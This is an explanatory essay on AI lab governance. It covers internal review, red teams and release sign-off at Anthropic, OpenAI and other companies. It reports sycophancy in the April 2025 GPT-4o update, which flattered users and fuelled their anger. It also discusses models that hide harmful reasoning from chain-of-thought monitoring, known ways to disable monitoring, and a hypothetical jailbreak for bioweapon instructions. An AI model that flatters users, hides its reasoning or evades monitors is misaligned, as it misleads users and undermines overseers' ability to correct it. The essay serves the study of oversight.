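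The reviewers could read the passages that Anthropic withheld from the public. In *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, a member of the team behind the report recalls that the Stress-Testing Team checked all the facts, did its own analysis of many of the results and wrote what was "basically" a critique. The Stress-Testing Team disagreed with some of the framing but agreed with the conclusion. According to Bowman and colleagues, both reviews also raised doubts about some of the arguments and evidence.

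The authors largely agreed with the reviews and substantially revised their account of how a model could cause harm. Anthropic also changed its training to make models' written reasoning more faithful and easier to monitor. Most of the late edits clarified what the situation had been that summer, without adding safeguards. The authors put some further improvements in an appendix. They thought more time and discussion could have settled some of the remaining disagreements, but they published on 28 October, along with both reviews, because the subject was timely and the open questions were hard.

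This was a sensible choice. Opus 4 was already in use, so waiting would not have protected anyone from it. The report was also quickly going out of date. By the time it came out, Anthropic had released Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, which it did not cover. Readers could also see that reviewers still had objections, whereas Anthropic's later survey on Opus 4.6 reported a unanimous result after Anthropic followed up with the dissenters.

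The stakes were low, though, because Opus 4 had not crossed the capability threshold that would have made such a report compulsory, and no release depended on the reviewers' answer. The reviewers also agreed with the main conclusion. The pilot is good evidence that Anthropic will publish criticism from its own staff, but it provides little evidence of how the company would respond if the same team called a model dangerous the week before launch.

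The exercise also exposed a weakness of internal review. The claim about covering tracks relied partly on Opus 4's written reasoning. If training punishes a model for writing down harmful thoughts, the model may learn to stop writing them down but still act on them. Anthropic acknowledged that its staff had misunderstood one another about this kind of training pressure, and that the confusion came to light only when METR asked questions, although the Stress-Testing Team had the same access to information. Shared errors are a problem for internal critics, as they are in staff surveys, because a critic may spend weeks on the logic of an argument without checking a fact that everyone takes for granted.

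### Internal criticism in later reports

Anthropic kept the Stress-Testing Team involved in 2026. In its review of the sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) mentions receiving a draft of the team's own review. Anthropic let the team, and technical employees more broadly, read the parts of that report it withheld from the public. It did the same for its April 2026 risk update on Claude Mythos Preview, and promised to ask reviewers whether the redactions were appropriate. This wide access is useful because an engineer outside the review teams may be the only person who knows that a sentence about the monitoring system is wrong.

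In the Mythos Preview update, Anthropic disclosed that it had found errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security during the model's development. It did not think they posed significant safety risks for a model that capable, but it admitted that the same rigour would not be enough for more capable ones. Critics can hold the company to that admission when the next model arrives. Anthropic's summary of the errors does not identify who found them, so readers cannot tell whether someone found them through the review process or by chance.

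Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report had a new kind of internal critic, since it included, according to Mowshowitz, a review by the company's own model, Claude. One concern in the review was that a company that knows what it will measure may end up training its models to look good on those measures. Claude's comments also led Mowshowitz to suspect that Anthropic had completely redacted one part of the report. A model is a poor judge of whether models like it are trustworthy, since a misaligned one would have reason to approve. But people can check any contradiction or missing step it points out.

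Anthropic also reviewed its strongest internal model, Model 2, before allowing staff to use it. This review was much shorter than a full Risk Report and consisted mainly of discussions among key people, who had to rely on evidence from earlier versions of the model. Anthropic then began with limited use in better-controlled settings. Mowshowitz questioned this order, arguing that if internal use is the greatest danger, the main review should come before it.

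As his objection suggests, written cases take a long time to review. The pilot took more than nine weeks to go from main draft to final version. A lab that wants written criticism before each internal deployment would need to keep one case up to date, so that reviewers only had to examine what had changed since the last model. The case for an unusually capable model would still take longer, because evidence from earlier models would count for less.

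The August report also showed how long a mistaken assumption can last. Anthropic had believed that it had removed almost all the leaks that let the system grading its models during training see their chain of thought, but it then found more. It estimated that the grader could see the chain of thought in 5.1% of training episodes for Mythos Preview, 2.7% for Claude Mythos 5 and 0.2% for Opus 4.6. The report came ten months after the pilot had exposed confusion about a closely related problem. Critics who used the chain of thought as evidence in the meantime were relying on something less trustworthy than they knew.

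Mowshowitz also complained that in several places Anthropic effectively conceded a point he would have made, then left its conclusion unchanged. Authors can address this by stating next to each objection they accept how much it changes the risk rating, even if it doesn't change it at all. METR made a similar recommendation in 2025, asking Anthropic to specify which evidence would change its conclusion if that evidence turned out to be wrong.

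In August, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment and lowered a rating it had given itself in February, The Next Web reported. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) quotes the company as saying it was less confident in its assessment of Model 2 than in earlier reports, because its most concrete tests no longer registered increases in ability. As tests become less useful, a lab has to rely more on argument, and therefore on the people whose job is to find flaws in that argument.

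### What a red team can stop

Suppose a red team finds, a week before launch, a prompt that gets instructions for a biological weapon past a model's filters. If the team's role is to supply evidence, it describes the prompt in a report and executives decide how much it matters. If the company has a rule that engineers must fix serious findings before launch, it delays the release until they have fixed the flaw and the red team has tried and failed to get around the fix. A red team with a veto could stop the launch even after the fix if it expects attackers to find similar prompts.

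The published procedures of Anthropic and OpenAI do not give red teams a veto. Executives at both companies make the final decision and may, but need not, treat a red team's finding as decisive.

In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI describes its safety evaluations as "blocking", meaning that they can stop a launch, and says they mostly covered direct harm by malicious users. The company also tested for hallucination and deception, but used those results more to track progress than to stop launches. With a blocking test, nobody needs the courage to hold up a launch alone, but the test catches only the problems that somebody thought to test for.

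When engineers must fix serious findings, staff argue instead about which findings are serious and whether they have been fixed. The rule offers little protection if the team that wants to launch decides both. It works better if the red team rates the severity of its own findings before it knows the launch date, and if the same testers repeat their tests after the fix.

Such a rule would also help with weaknesses the company already knows about. Before the August 2026 report, a METR staff member attacked Anthropic's internal monitoring and found several new vulnerabilities, none as severe as those it already knew of. Mowshowitz first took this as good news, but while he was editing his post, Claude Opus pointed out that it was less reassuring because it meant Anthropic knew of worse problems, and he agreed. The report had disclosed simple ways to disable the monitoring. A deadline for fixing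 these known weaknesses would probably have done more good than another search for new ones.

Giving a red team more power also doesn't help if the team isn't skilled enough. Mowshowitz reads the report as showing that the UK AI Security Institute was much better at finding new jailbreaks than Anthropic's other sources. Anthropic wants its internal red team to be better at finding potential jailbreaks than all the participants in its bug bounty programmes, which pay outsiders to report flaws. Until the team reaches that level, its failure to find a problem is weak evidence that attackers will fail too. Executives might wrongly treat a less skilled team's unused veto as approval.

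### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI had to decide whether to release an update to GPT-4o, the model that then powered ChatGPT, when expert testers were uneasy about it but the other checks looked good. The release was routine, since OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in the previous year, and the company did not plan to announce this one.

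OpenAI trains its models partly by rewarding answers that score well on measures such as correctness, safety and whether users like them. For this update, it added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers, and made changes intended to improve the model's use of memory and fresher data. Each change looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI later concluded that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear). The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

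Automated tests of the update's ability and behaviour generally looked good. In an A/B test, which compares the reactions of users given the new version with those of everyone else, the small group who tried it seemed to like it. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, and its safety evaluations looked mainly for other kinds of harm. Yet staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, and researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance.

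Internal experts also spent time talking to the model, a step OpenAI informally calls a "vibe check". Some reported that its behaviour felt slightly off. None explicitly flagged sycophancy, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. OpenAI had to decide whether these impressions alone justified holding back an update that had scored well. It chose to launch because the users who had tried the update responded well.

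The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night, the company changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before each conversation, to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. In its post-mortem on 2 May, OpenAI wrote that launching the model had been "the wrong call" and that the testers had been picking up on a problem its other checks missed.

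Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* collects statements by OpenAI staff about the update. Aidan McLaughlin, who designs models there, wrote that it had originally launched with a system message that had unintended effects. Joanne Jang, then head of model behaviour, said the company had not built enough nuance into its use of user feedback.

The developer and blogger Willison (2025) thought OpenAI's biggest mistake was letting automated tests and A/B results overrule the vibe checks. The A/B results also deserved less weight than they got because people tend to give good ratings to a model that flatters them, so OpenAI should have expected high scores whether the model was excellent or sycophantic. The company had also trained the model on thumbs-up ratings, which made such ratings a poor independent check when it used them as one of its measures in A/B tests.

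The decision to release the update was probably difficult. The newsletter Interconnects points out that strange models are common in AI development and that it can be very hard to tell what is wrong with one. Its author guesses that OpenAI had hundreds of signals to look at before the release. OpenAI's post-mortem doesn't reveal how often testers had felt uneasy about updates that turned out to be fine. If they felt uneasy about every update, their unease was almost no help in identifying a bad one.

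Suppose 10 of every 100 updates are bad, and testers feel uneasy about 8 of the bad ones and 18 of the 90 good ones. Of the 26 updates that worry them, 8 (31%) are bad. A company that considers a bad launch nine times as harmful as a needless delay should stop any update with more than a 10% chance of being bad, so it should act on the testers' unease even though most of the updates that worry them are good. These numbers are invented, but a lab could find its own by recording what its testers thought of each update before launch and how the update turned out.

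The testers' warning would also have been more useful if someone had turned "it feels off" into a claim that engineers could test. OpenAI could have asked the uneasy testers for the conversations that bothered them, looked for what those had in common, and checked whether the previous version behaved the same way. If the common feature was flattery, a crude test for it might have taken a day or two to build, a small delay for an update that the company had to withdraw within days.

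After the launch, OpenAI promised to treat issues such as hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality as reasons to block a release, even if the evidence came from indirect measurements or staff impressions and A/B tests looked good. It began adding sycophancy tests to its launch process, gave more weight to hands-on testing, and planned to let volunteers try some updates early. It also committed to announcing even subtle updates and explaining their known limitations.

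These rules allow a tester's impression to block a launch, but they don't specify who decides whether an impression is serious enough. The testers did not receive a veto, so they would still have to persuade someone who has seen good scores and is responsible for delivering the launch. OpenAI could make the testers' objections harder to dismiss by requiring that person to answer each one in writing before the launch.

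### Experiments on assigned critics

Psychologists and management researchers have tested whether groups decide better when someone is assigned to disagree. In 1986 David Schweiger, William Sandberg and James Ragan had small groups of MBA students analyse a business case and recommend a strategy, using one of three discussion methods. In the consensus groups, members talked freely until they reached a decision everyone could accept. In the devil's advocacy groups, half the group made a recommendation and the other half criticised it without offering an alternative. In the dialectical inquiry groups, the second half had to produce a rival recommendation based on opposite assumptions, and the two sides then debated.

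Both kinds of organised conflict, dialectical inquiry and devil's advocacy, led to better recommendations and assumptions than consensus. Dialectical inquiry also brought out better assumptions than devil's advocacy. But members of consensus groups were more satisfied, accepted their group's decision more readily and were keener to keep working together. When Schweiger, Sandberg and Paula Rechner repeated the comparison with practising managers in 1989, organised conflict again produced better decisions.

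In a 1990 meta-analysis of many such experiments, Charles Schwenk found that devil's advocacy led to better decisions than giving people an expert's recommendation without criticism. The evidence that dialectical inquiry also did better was weaker, and he found no reliable overall difference between the two methods. Writing a rival plan may therefore not always be worth the extra work.

The critics in these experiments were playing a part. A 2001 study by Charlan Nemeth, Keith Brown and John Rogers tested whether that matters by comparing groups in which one member sincerely disagreed with the majority with groups in which one member argued the same side as an assigned devil's advocate. Some of the devil's advocate groups did not know what the advocate really thought, some knew that the advocate believed the arguments, and some knew that the advocate did not. Groups with a sincere dissenter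 came up with more solutions, and more original ones, than any of the three kinds of devil's advocate group, including those that knew the advocate believed the arguments.

In a companion study from the same year, Nemeth and colleagues found that a devil's advocate could also backfire by prompting people to think of more reasons for the view they already held. They may have felt that they had now considered the other side. Executives at an AI lab who ask someone to argue against a launch for ten minutes at the end of a meeting could become more confident without learning anything about the model.

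The experiments are a limited guide to AI labs. Most of the groups were strangers who met once, had nothing to lose and worked on problems with no clearly correct answer. In the 1986 study, decisions counted as better if judges rated them more highly. Nemeth and her colleagues measured the range of people's ideas but did not test whether those ideas led to better choices. A member of a stress-testing team has months to study a model, can run new tests and may have to work for years with the people whose argument she attacks. The size of any benefit in the experiments is therefore weak evidence of its size at Anthropic or OpenAI, though the comparisons between methods still suggest some ways to set up a team.

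A lab should choose at least some of its critics from people who already doubt its conclusions, and let them decide which claims to challenge. It also helps if the team is willing to say when it agrees, because a permanent critic's objections can start to look like part of the job, and they are more informative if the team sometimes approves. The Stress-Testing Team did this in the pilot, when it accepted the overall risk rating but disputed parts of the argument for it.

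A lab could borrow from dialectical inquiry and ask its critics to write the best case that the model is dangerous, starting from their own assumptions and before they read the official case. Someone who edits a colleague's argument tends to accept its structure and may never notice a danger it leaves out. But writing a second case takes scarce experts away from other work, and Schwenk's results are a reason to reserve it for claims on which a release depends.

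The finding about satisfaction matters more for a standing team than it did for students, who could stop working together afterwards. If organised conflict makes people less keen to work together, colleagues whose launches are delayed may stop inviting the critics to early discussions. A lab can reduce that danger by giving critics a right to see data and draft reports, so that they don't depend on the product team's goodwill. Someone who isn't responsible for the launch should also decide the critics' pay and promotion.

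## Who recommends, who signs and who can reverse the decision

An internal critic can find a flaw in the case for a release, but other people decide whether the flaw should stop the release. At both OpenAI and Anthropic, the chief executive is at the top of the written procedure. The companies differ in who else must agree, how much of the criticism reaches the people who decide, and when the board hears about it.

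### OpenAI: a committee advises and the chief executive decides

The April 2025 version of the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's procedure for severe risks, covers every frontier model the company plans to release, internal agents that substantially advance the frontier, and updates that turn out to be much more capable than expected. When it is unclear whether the framework covers a model, the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) makes the final decision. The SAG also approves the threat models, which describe how an AI system could contribute to severe harm and guide the choice of tests. The SAG only advises on releases, but it has real control over which models are reviewed and what they are tested for.

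Staff run the automated tests and send the SAG a Capabilities Report. The SAG then decides whether the model has crossed a threshold, or asks for a deep dive first. If it concludes that the model has crossed one, it reads the Safeguards Report and considers how much risk other companies' models already pose. It then recommends release, asks for more evidence, or calls for stronger safeguards or different conditions of release.

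OpenAI wants the SAG's recommendations to be "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk. This is reasonable, since a committee would soon lose influence if it demanded a three-month study when limiting access would be enough. But it means the SAG's advice may already include a compromise with product needs before executives make their own.

The SAG's chair makes its final decision when one is needed. Suppose four of seven members think a filter is too weak, but the chair disagrees and recommends release. OpenAI promises to document the SAG's decision and reasoning, but the framework doesn't require a vote count or a statement from those who disagreed. A good chair would mention the split, but if the chair didn't, the chief executive could approve the release without learning that most of the committee opposed it.

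OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group (SAG) sends its recommendation to "OpenAI Leadership", meaning the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates. That person decides whether to release the model and accepts the residual risk. The framework doesn't restrict who can be designated, so it could be someone who is also responsible for the product. Leadership also appoints the SAG's chair and members, and can reappoint members when their one-year terms end. A member who has opposed several launches might reasonably wonder whether they will be reappointed if they object again.

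Leadership can also decide without the SAG taking part, and the current wording doesn't require executives to ask for its advice. OpenAI explains that the SAG does not have the ability to "filibuster", a term for blocking a vote in a legislature by refusing to stop talking. Delay is a real problem, because a committee that can always ask for one more test can hold up a release indefinitely. But OpenAI could have solved it by giving the SAG a deadline, such as five working days, after which executives could go ahead without its advice.

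A committee of OpenAI's board can review the decision afterward and ask for reports, and the board can reverse it. Employees can request a summary of the test results and of the SAG's recommendation, with some limits for highly sensitive information. An engineer who suspects that executives overruled the SAG can compare its recommendation with what the company did. But she has to know to ask for the summary, and it doesn't have to include leadership's reasons for disagreeing. OpenAI promises to publish its reasoning for major deployments, but it doesn't promise to publish the SAG's recommendation.

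### Anthropic: two executives sign

Under version 3.4 of the Responsible Scaling Policy, in effect since 8 July 2026, Anthropic's main sign-off procedure applies to the Risk Report. It has four steps:

1. Subject experts assess the risks and draft the report.
2. They ask colleagues, and usually some trusted outsiders, to look for weak methods, gaps in the analysis and missing evidence.
3. The chief executive and the RSO receive the report together with the internal feedback and any external feedback that is available. They decide whether the risk assessment is adequate and what it means for development and deployment.
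4. They promptly send their decision, the report and the internal feedback to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that chooses some of Anthropic's directors.

A critic at Anthropic has a better chance of reaching the decision-makers than a dissenting member of the SAG does, because the executives and the board receive the feedback itself, without a chair first having to settle on a single view. Employees see less of the feedback, because the policy requires Anthropic to share the final report with them but doesn't require it to share the criticism.

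The policy doesn't specify what happens if the chief executive and the RSO disagree. The most natural reading is that both have to approve, which would give the RSO a veto. But the policy also doesn't specify who appoints the RSO or who can remove them. If the chief executive can do both, they could get around a veto by replacing the RSO.

The RSO also oversees the policy and the resources for it, reviews major contracts, interprets unclear rules and receives reports of possible breaches. Having one person do all this makes it easier to get a quick and consistent answer. But the RSO may then have to judge whether a programme they run has done enough, under a rule they have interpreted themselves. In October 2024, Anthropic announced that Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer, was serving as RSO. He understood the technology well, but he also helped lead the company whose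 plans he had to check. Anthropic deals with the most obvious conflict by letting staff take complaints about the RSO to a board member.

The four steps also leave a gap, because Anthropic may release a model between Risk Reports. The RSO is responsible for approving these deployments based on the company's risk assessments. But even when a more capable model calls for a separate analysis, the policy doesn't require colleagues to criticise that analysis before release. For some models deployed only internally between reports, the company has to explain in the next Risk Report how it made the decision and whether the decision still looks reasonable. This explanation may improve later decisions, but the model has already been deployed by then.

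An Anthropic executive might argue that a release adds little danger because other companies' models already pose similar risks. If this argument plays a major role in the case for going ahead, Anthropic's rules require the board and the trust to approve the Risk Report as well.

OpenAI may lower its own requirements if another developer releases a highly capable model without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm the facts rigorously and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also acknowledge the change publicly and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. These conditions are demanding, but the executives who want the release can decide whether the company has met them. Anthropic's extra signatures protect better against wishful thinking, since a competitor's release is the argument that an executive under commercial pressure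 is most likely to find convincing.

### How OpenAI's rules changed

OpenAI created the SAG in the first version of its framework, a beta published in December 2023. The chief executive or someone they designated already made the decisions, and the board could reverse them. But the beta put a firmer limit on what executives could approve. Staff rated a model's risk in each area as low, medium, high or critical, and the company could deploy the model only if every rating was medium or lower with safeguards in place.

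In 2025 OpenAI removed the low and medium levels. It now judges a model that has reached the High threshold on whether its safeguards reduce the risk enough. OpenAI had a good reason to change the old method, which reran the capability tests on the model with its safeguards in place. A model that refuses the test questions gets a low score even if a skilled attacker could easily get past the refusals. The new method examines each safeguard separately, which should give executives better information. It also gives them more discretion, because they can overrule the SAG on whether the safeguards are sufficient, whereas a high rating under the beta ruled out deployment.

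The board's access to information changed too. In 2023 OpenAI planned for the SAG to send its reports to leadership and the board at the same time. In 2025 it instead promised the board's safety committee "visibility into processes" and let it require reports, so directors now need to know there is something worth asking about before they request one.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the May 2026 document on legal compliance, refers readers to the 2025 text for details of who decides on deployments. Its most useful addition is a written justification for accepting a model's risk. The justification draws on the SAG's recommendations and must include the foreseeable conditions under which it might stop being valid.

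A justification that states the conditions for a release could help someone who loses an argument about it. Suppose a tester thinks attackers will soon learn to get past a filter, and executives disagree. The justification could state that the release is acceptable as long as the company finds no more than one serious bypass a month. If the company finds three in the first month, the tester can ask executives to reopen the decision without having to win the original argument.

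The 2026 framework also covers much smaller disasters than the older Preparedness Framework does. Its definition of systemic risk includes a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses. OpenAI therefore has to justify accepting some risks that the Preparedness Framework leaves out. The board of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary oversees these risks for European purposes.

### How Anthropic's rules changed

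Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, from May 2025, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer made the decisions. Experts wrote a Capability Report arguing that a model was far enough below the thresholds, and the two executives decided whether the argument was convincing. If it wasn't, the company had to treat the model as if it had crossed the threshold and apply a specified set of safeguards. Since version 3.0, the executives have had much more freedom to decide how a given level of risk should affect a release.

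Internal critics gained a more regular role in return. Under version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic collected feedback on its reports mainly to improve its future methods, and was only "likely" to ask for it before a decision on a high-stakes issue. Version 3.0, which took effect in February 2026, made feedback from "separate internal reviewers" a regular step before the executives approved a Risk Report.

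The board and the trust now learn of deployment decisions later. Version 2.2 required the executives to share a deployment decision with both bodies before moving forward. Since version 3.0, the executives have had to share it promptly after approving the report. A director can still object at that point, but it is easier to stop a launch than to withdraw a model that customers are already using.

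In version 3.1, which followed in April, Anthropic replaced the line about separate reviewers with a promise to "solicit comprehensive internal feedback" and added that authors could use the feedback to improve the report. In the policy's changelog, Anthropic mentions a change to how it uses internal feedback and describes the revisions as mostly clarifications. In the update on its website, it describes two other changes and "smaller edits for style and clarity" but doesn't mention feedback.

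Letting authors correct their report is a good idea, because they can fix the mistakes reviewers find and the executives still receive the feedback itself. Dropping the word "separate" is more worrying. Two people who wrote different chapters could now review each other's work, and this would count as internal feedback under the policy. Anthropic may well continue to use independent critics such as its Stress-Testing Team, but the policy no longer requires it to.

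Version 3.4 changed which employees can read the whole argument:

| Version | What Anthropic shares with staff |
|---|---|
| 2.2 (May 2025) | Summaries for staff with regular clearance, and lightly redacted reports for a smaller group |
| 3.0 (February 2026) | Unredacted Risk Reports for staff with regular clearance |
| 3.4 (July 2026) | Unredacted Risk Reports for at least 200 employees, and lightly redacted ones for staff with regular clearance |

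Anthropic explained that some information important to the risk assessment is too sensitive to share widely in a growing company. Two hundred readers are enough to catch many mistakes, and most staff still see more than they did in 2025. But the policy doesn't specify who chooses the 200, and the readers will catch fewer mistakes if they all work closely with the authors.

According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026), Anthropic thinks that rules against dangerous deployments may also need to cover the pace of research. The company would then have to decide who signs off on that pace as well as on models.

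The two companies also differ in how they change their rules. At OpenAI, the SAG reviews proposed changes to the Preparedness Framework and leadership decides, although the board can step in. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the RSO propose changes, but the board must approve them after consulting the trust. An OpenAI executive can therefore remove an inconvenient rule more easily than an Anthropic executive can.

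### Sign-off at five other companies

Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and xAI described their procedures more briefly in frameworks they published in 2025. They may have changed their practice since.

Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework relies on councils more than on individual executives. When a model reaches an alert threshold, a body such as the company's AGI Safety Council reviews and approves the plan for dealing with the risk. The framework doesn't explain how a council should decide if its members disagree.

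At Microsoft, staff write a recommendation arguing that safeguards have reduced the risk to an acceptable level and that the benefits outweigh the remaining risk. The executives responsible for AI governance, or their delegates, then decide, which has the advantage of leaving the decision to people whose job is governance. At Meta, a leadership team can approve a model, ask for more tests or require further safeguards.

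Amazon's testers have to report any model above a critical threshold to the head of the team that built it, the chief security officer and legal counsel. Senior leaders then approve the safeguards and decide whether to launch. Because the security officer and legal counsel also get the report, the team's head would find it harder to hide a bad result.

xAI's framework of August 2025 contains the least detail. The company planned to appoint a "risk owner" for each major area of risk but did not specify who approves a release.

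| Company | Who drafts | Who advises | Who decides | Who can reverse it | Does a minority view go on record? | Do staff see the reasoning? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Staff | SAG | Chief executive or a designated person | Board | No requirement | Summary on request |
| Anthropic | Subject experts | Colleagues and usually outsiders | Chief executive and RSO | No explicit rule in the policy | Internal feedback goes to the executives, board and trust | Full report for at least 200, lightly redacted for others with regular clearance |
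| Google DeepMind | Company staff | No separate adviser named | Company councils | No explicit rule | No requirement | No requirement |
| Microsoft | Company staff | Staff, in a recommendation | Executives responsible for AI governance, or delegates | No explicit rule | No requirement | No requirement |
| Meta | Research and product teams | Reviewers from several fields | Leadership team | No explicit rule | No requirement | No requirement |
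| Amazon | Evaluation team | No separate adviser named | Senior leadership | No explicit rule | No requirement | No requirement |
| xAI | Not specified | Planned risk owners | Not specified | No explicit rule | No requirement | No requirement |

A company's board can normally overrule its executives, even if the safety framework has no explicit rule for reversing a decision. A written rule makes this easier, because a director can follow the procedure instead of starting a confrontation with the chief executive.

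### Should executives be able to overrule safety advice?

Critics of these arrangements worry that the people who make the final decision have strong commercial reasons to release. The formula for false alarms and misses shows why this matters even if the executives are honest. If a miss would be 99 times as bad for society as a false alarm, a release should go ahead only if the risk is below 1%. But the company bears all the harm of a false alarm, in lost sales, and might bear only a tenth of the harm of a miss, because most of the victims would be strangers. For the company, a miss is then only about ten times as bad as a false alarm, and the limit rises to about 9%. An executive who agreed with every safety researcher about the facts could still approve a release at a 5% risk.

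Competition adds to the pressure. In Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, an Anthropic executive defended ending the company's pause commitment by pointing to competitors "blazing ahead". Anyone deciding on a particular launch could reason the same way.

Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic could require its board to approve the deployment of models above a certain capability level. They think this would add little burden and make the company more accountable. They also point out that Anthropic sets its own safety goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact. Board approval would help only if the directors had enough time and knowledge to question what the executives told them.

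Mowshowitz concludes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the policy ultimately depends on trusting Anthropic, since the company can change it at any time and he sees little in it that would be binding. He counts among its most important parts the points where the chief executive, the chief science officer, the board or the Long-Term Benefit Trust could veto a big advance in capabilities. However, the policy requires the board and the trust to approve the Risk Report only when its case depends heavily on competitors.

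One argument for letting an executive decide is that it prevents deadlock. If a committee has to agree and cannot, the model stays as it is, whether unreleased or already in use, even though nobody chose that outcome and it may not be the safer one.

Another argument is about responsibility. When many officials contribute to a decision, it becomes hard to hold any of them responsible. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the "problem of many hands" in 1980. If nine people approve a release that goes wrong, each can blame the other eight. British banking regulators ran into this problem after the 2008 financial crisis, and since 2016 they have required banks to name the senior manager responsible for each main part of the business.

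Incentives can bias safety advisers too. A member of the SAG might expect blame for a disaster but little credit for a medical discovery that came three months sooner, so she may object too often. Somebody has to weigh the advice against the benefits of release, and a chief executive at least sees both the advice and the benefits.

Executives can also use their authority to be more careful than the rules require. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reports that Anthropic stopped the general release of new advanced models in November so that its safety and security measures could keep up. Its chief executive, Amodei, announced the pause in the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He writes that the company has often given up revenue or a substantial part of its commercial lead for its mission, and that it would stop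 building AI if it came to believe it could not do so safely.

The pause is good evidence that a lab's executives will sometimes accept a commercial cost for safety. But the critics worry mainly about cases where the advisers want to stop and the chief executive does not, and a pause the chief executive supports provides little evidence about those. The pause also shows how much depends on one person's judgement, since nothing in the Responsible Scaling Policy prevents the same executives from ending it when they choose.

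The defenders make a good case for having one person decide, but they don't show that this person should also choose the advisers or be free to keep the reasons for rejecting their advice private. Under European Union law, a bank's head of risk management must be an independent senior manager, and the bank cannot remove them without the approval of the board in its supervisory role. Executives still run the bank, but they cannot easily remove someone who keeps bringing them bad news. OpenAI could give the SAG's members the same protection, and Anthropic could give it to the RSO, without creating any new risk of deadlock.

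A commitment that executives cannot overrule would go further, but its strength would still depend on who can rewrite it. In his personal post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Holden Karnofsky, the Anthropic employee who led the 2026 rewrite, stresses that the company had always been able to revise its policy, although many people thought it had bound itself. Anthropic's board has to approve such revisions, so staff who want a firm limit on executive power need to persuade directors as well as executives.

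Whether executives should have the power to overrule advice also depends on how well they use it. Suppose a committee objects to 20 releases, 10 of which are dangerous, and the chief executive overrules half of the objections. If she is good at recognising false alarms, she might release eight safe models and two dangerous ones. If she overrules the committee whenever a lot of revenue is at stake, and revenue is unrelated to danger, she will release about five of each. An outsider who knew only how many objections she overruled could not tell whether she was good at recognising false alarms.

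The company could learn more by logging every objection, the executive's reason for rejecting it, the revenue at stake and any problems that appeared after release. Jailbreaks and failed safeguards are common enough to reveal a pattern within a year or two. The written justifications in OpenAI's 2026 framework could form part of this log if they also recorded what the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) had advised.

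## Vetoes and default rules when reviewers do not agree

Reviewers can read the same evidence, hear each other out and still disagree about a release. A company can decide in advance how many objections will stop a release and what will happen if nobody can settle the question. A rule that blocks more unsafe releases usually blocks more safe ones too, so the best rule depends on how bad it would be to allow an unsafe release or block a safe one.

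### The cost of delay and the cost of disaster

A company that is unsure about a model can release it now or delay it. Call the probability of a disaster after release *p*, the harm from a disaster *H*, and the loss from a delay *D*. The company should delay when *p* is greater than *D* / (*D* + *H*), according to the earlier formula for false alarms and misses. That formula includes the loss from a delay only if the model was safe. If the company also counts the loss from delays that turn out to be justified, the threshold becomes *D* / *H*, which is almost the same when a disaster is much worse than a delay.

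Suppose a delay would cost $50 million (*D*) and a disaster would cost $10 billion (*H*). The limit, meaning the chance of disaster above which delaying has the lower expected cost, is 50 / 10,050, or about 0.5%. Three reviewers all put the chance of disaster at 2%. The first accepts both costs and votes to delay. The second thinks a disaster would cost only $1 billion, which raises her limit to 4.8%, so she votes to release. The third accepts the $10 billion but thinks the delay would cost $500 million in total because the company would lose a contract. His limit is also 4.8%, so he votes to release. The three could quickly find the source of their disagreement by comparing their figures for *D* and *H*, which they might never do if they only argued about test results.

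The formula holds only if a delay removes the danger. But a model that sits unused for six weeks is as dangerous afterwards as before, unless somebody uses the time to improve its safeguards or learn more about it. If a delay lowers the probability of disaster from *p* to *q*, it is worthwhile when (*p* − *q*) × *H* is greater than *D*. With a $10 billion disaster, lowering the chance from 2% to 1% prevents $100 million of expected harm, which justifies a $50 million delay. Lowering it to 1.8% prevents only $20 million, which does not. Anyone who asks for a delay should therefore explain what the company will do during it.

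### How many objections should stop a release?

Imagine a panel of five reviewers who judge each model independently. Each objects to a safe model 10% of the time and misses the danger in a dangerous one 30% of the time. If any one of them can veto a release, a safe model gets through only when all five approve. The chance of that is 0.9 to the power of five, or 59%, so the panel stops 41% of safe releases. A dangerous model gets through only when all five miss the danger, which has a chance of 0.3 to the power of five, or 0.24%. If the company requires more objections, the false alarms fall and the misses rise:

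| Objections needed to stop a release | Safe releases stopped | Dangerous releases allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (anyone can veto) | 41% | 0.24% |
| 2 | 8.1% | 3.1% |
| 3 (majority) | 0.9% | 16% |
| 4 | 0.05% | 47% |
| 5 (anyone can approve) | 0.001% | 83% |

The best rule depends on how common dangerous models are and on the ratio of *H* to *D*. If one model in 100 is dangerous, a single veto has the lowest expected loss only when a disaster is more than about 1,150 times as bad as a delay. If the ratio is between about 55 and 1,150, as in the example above, where it was 200, the company should require two objections. But OpenAI's framework deals with harms of hundreds of billions of dollars. A $200 billion disaster is 4,000 times as bad as a $50 million delay, so a single veto has the lowest expected loss there, even with its many false alarms.

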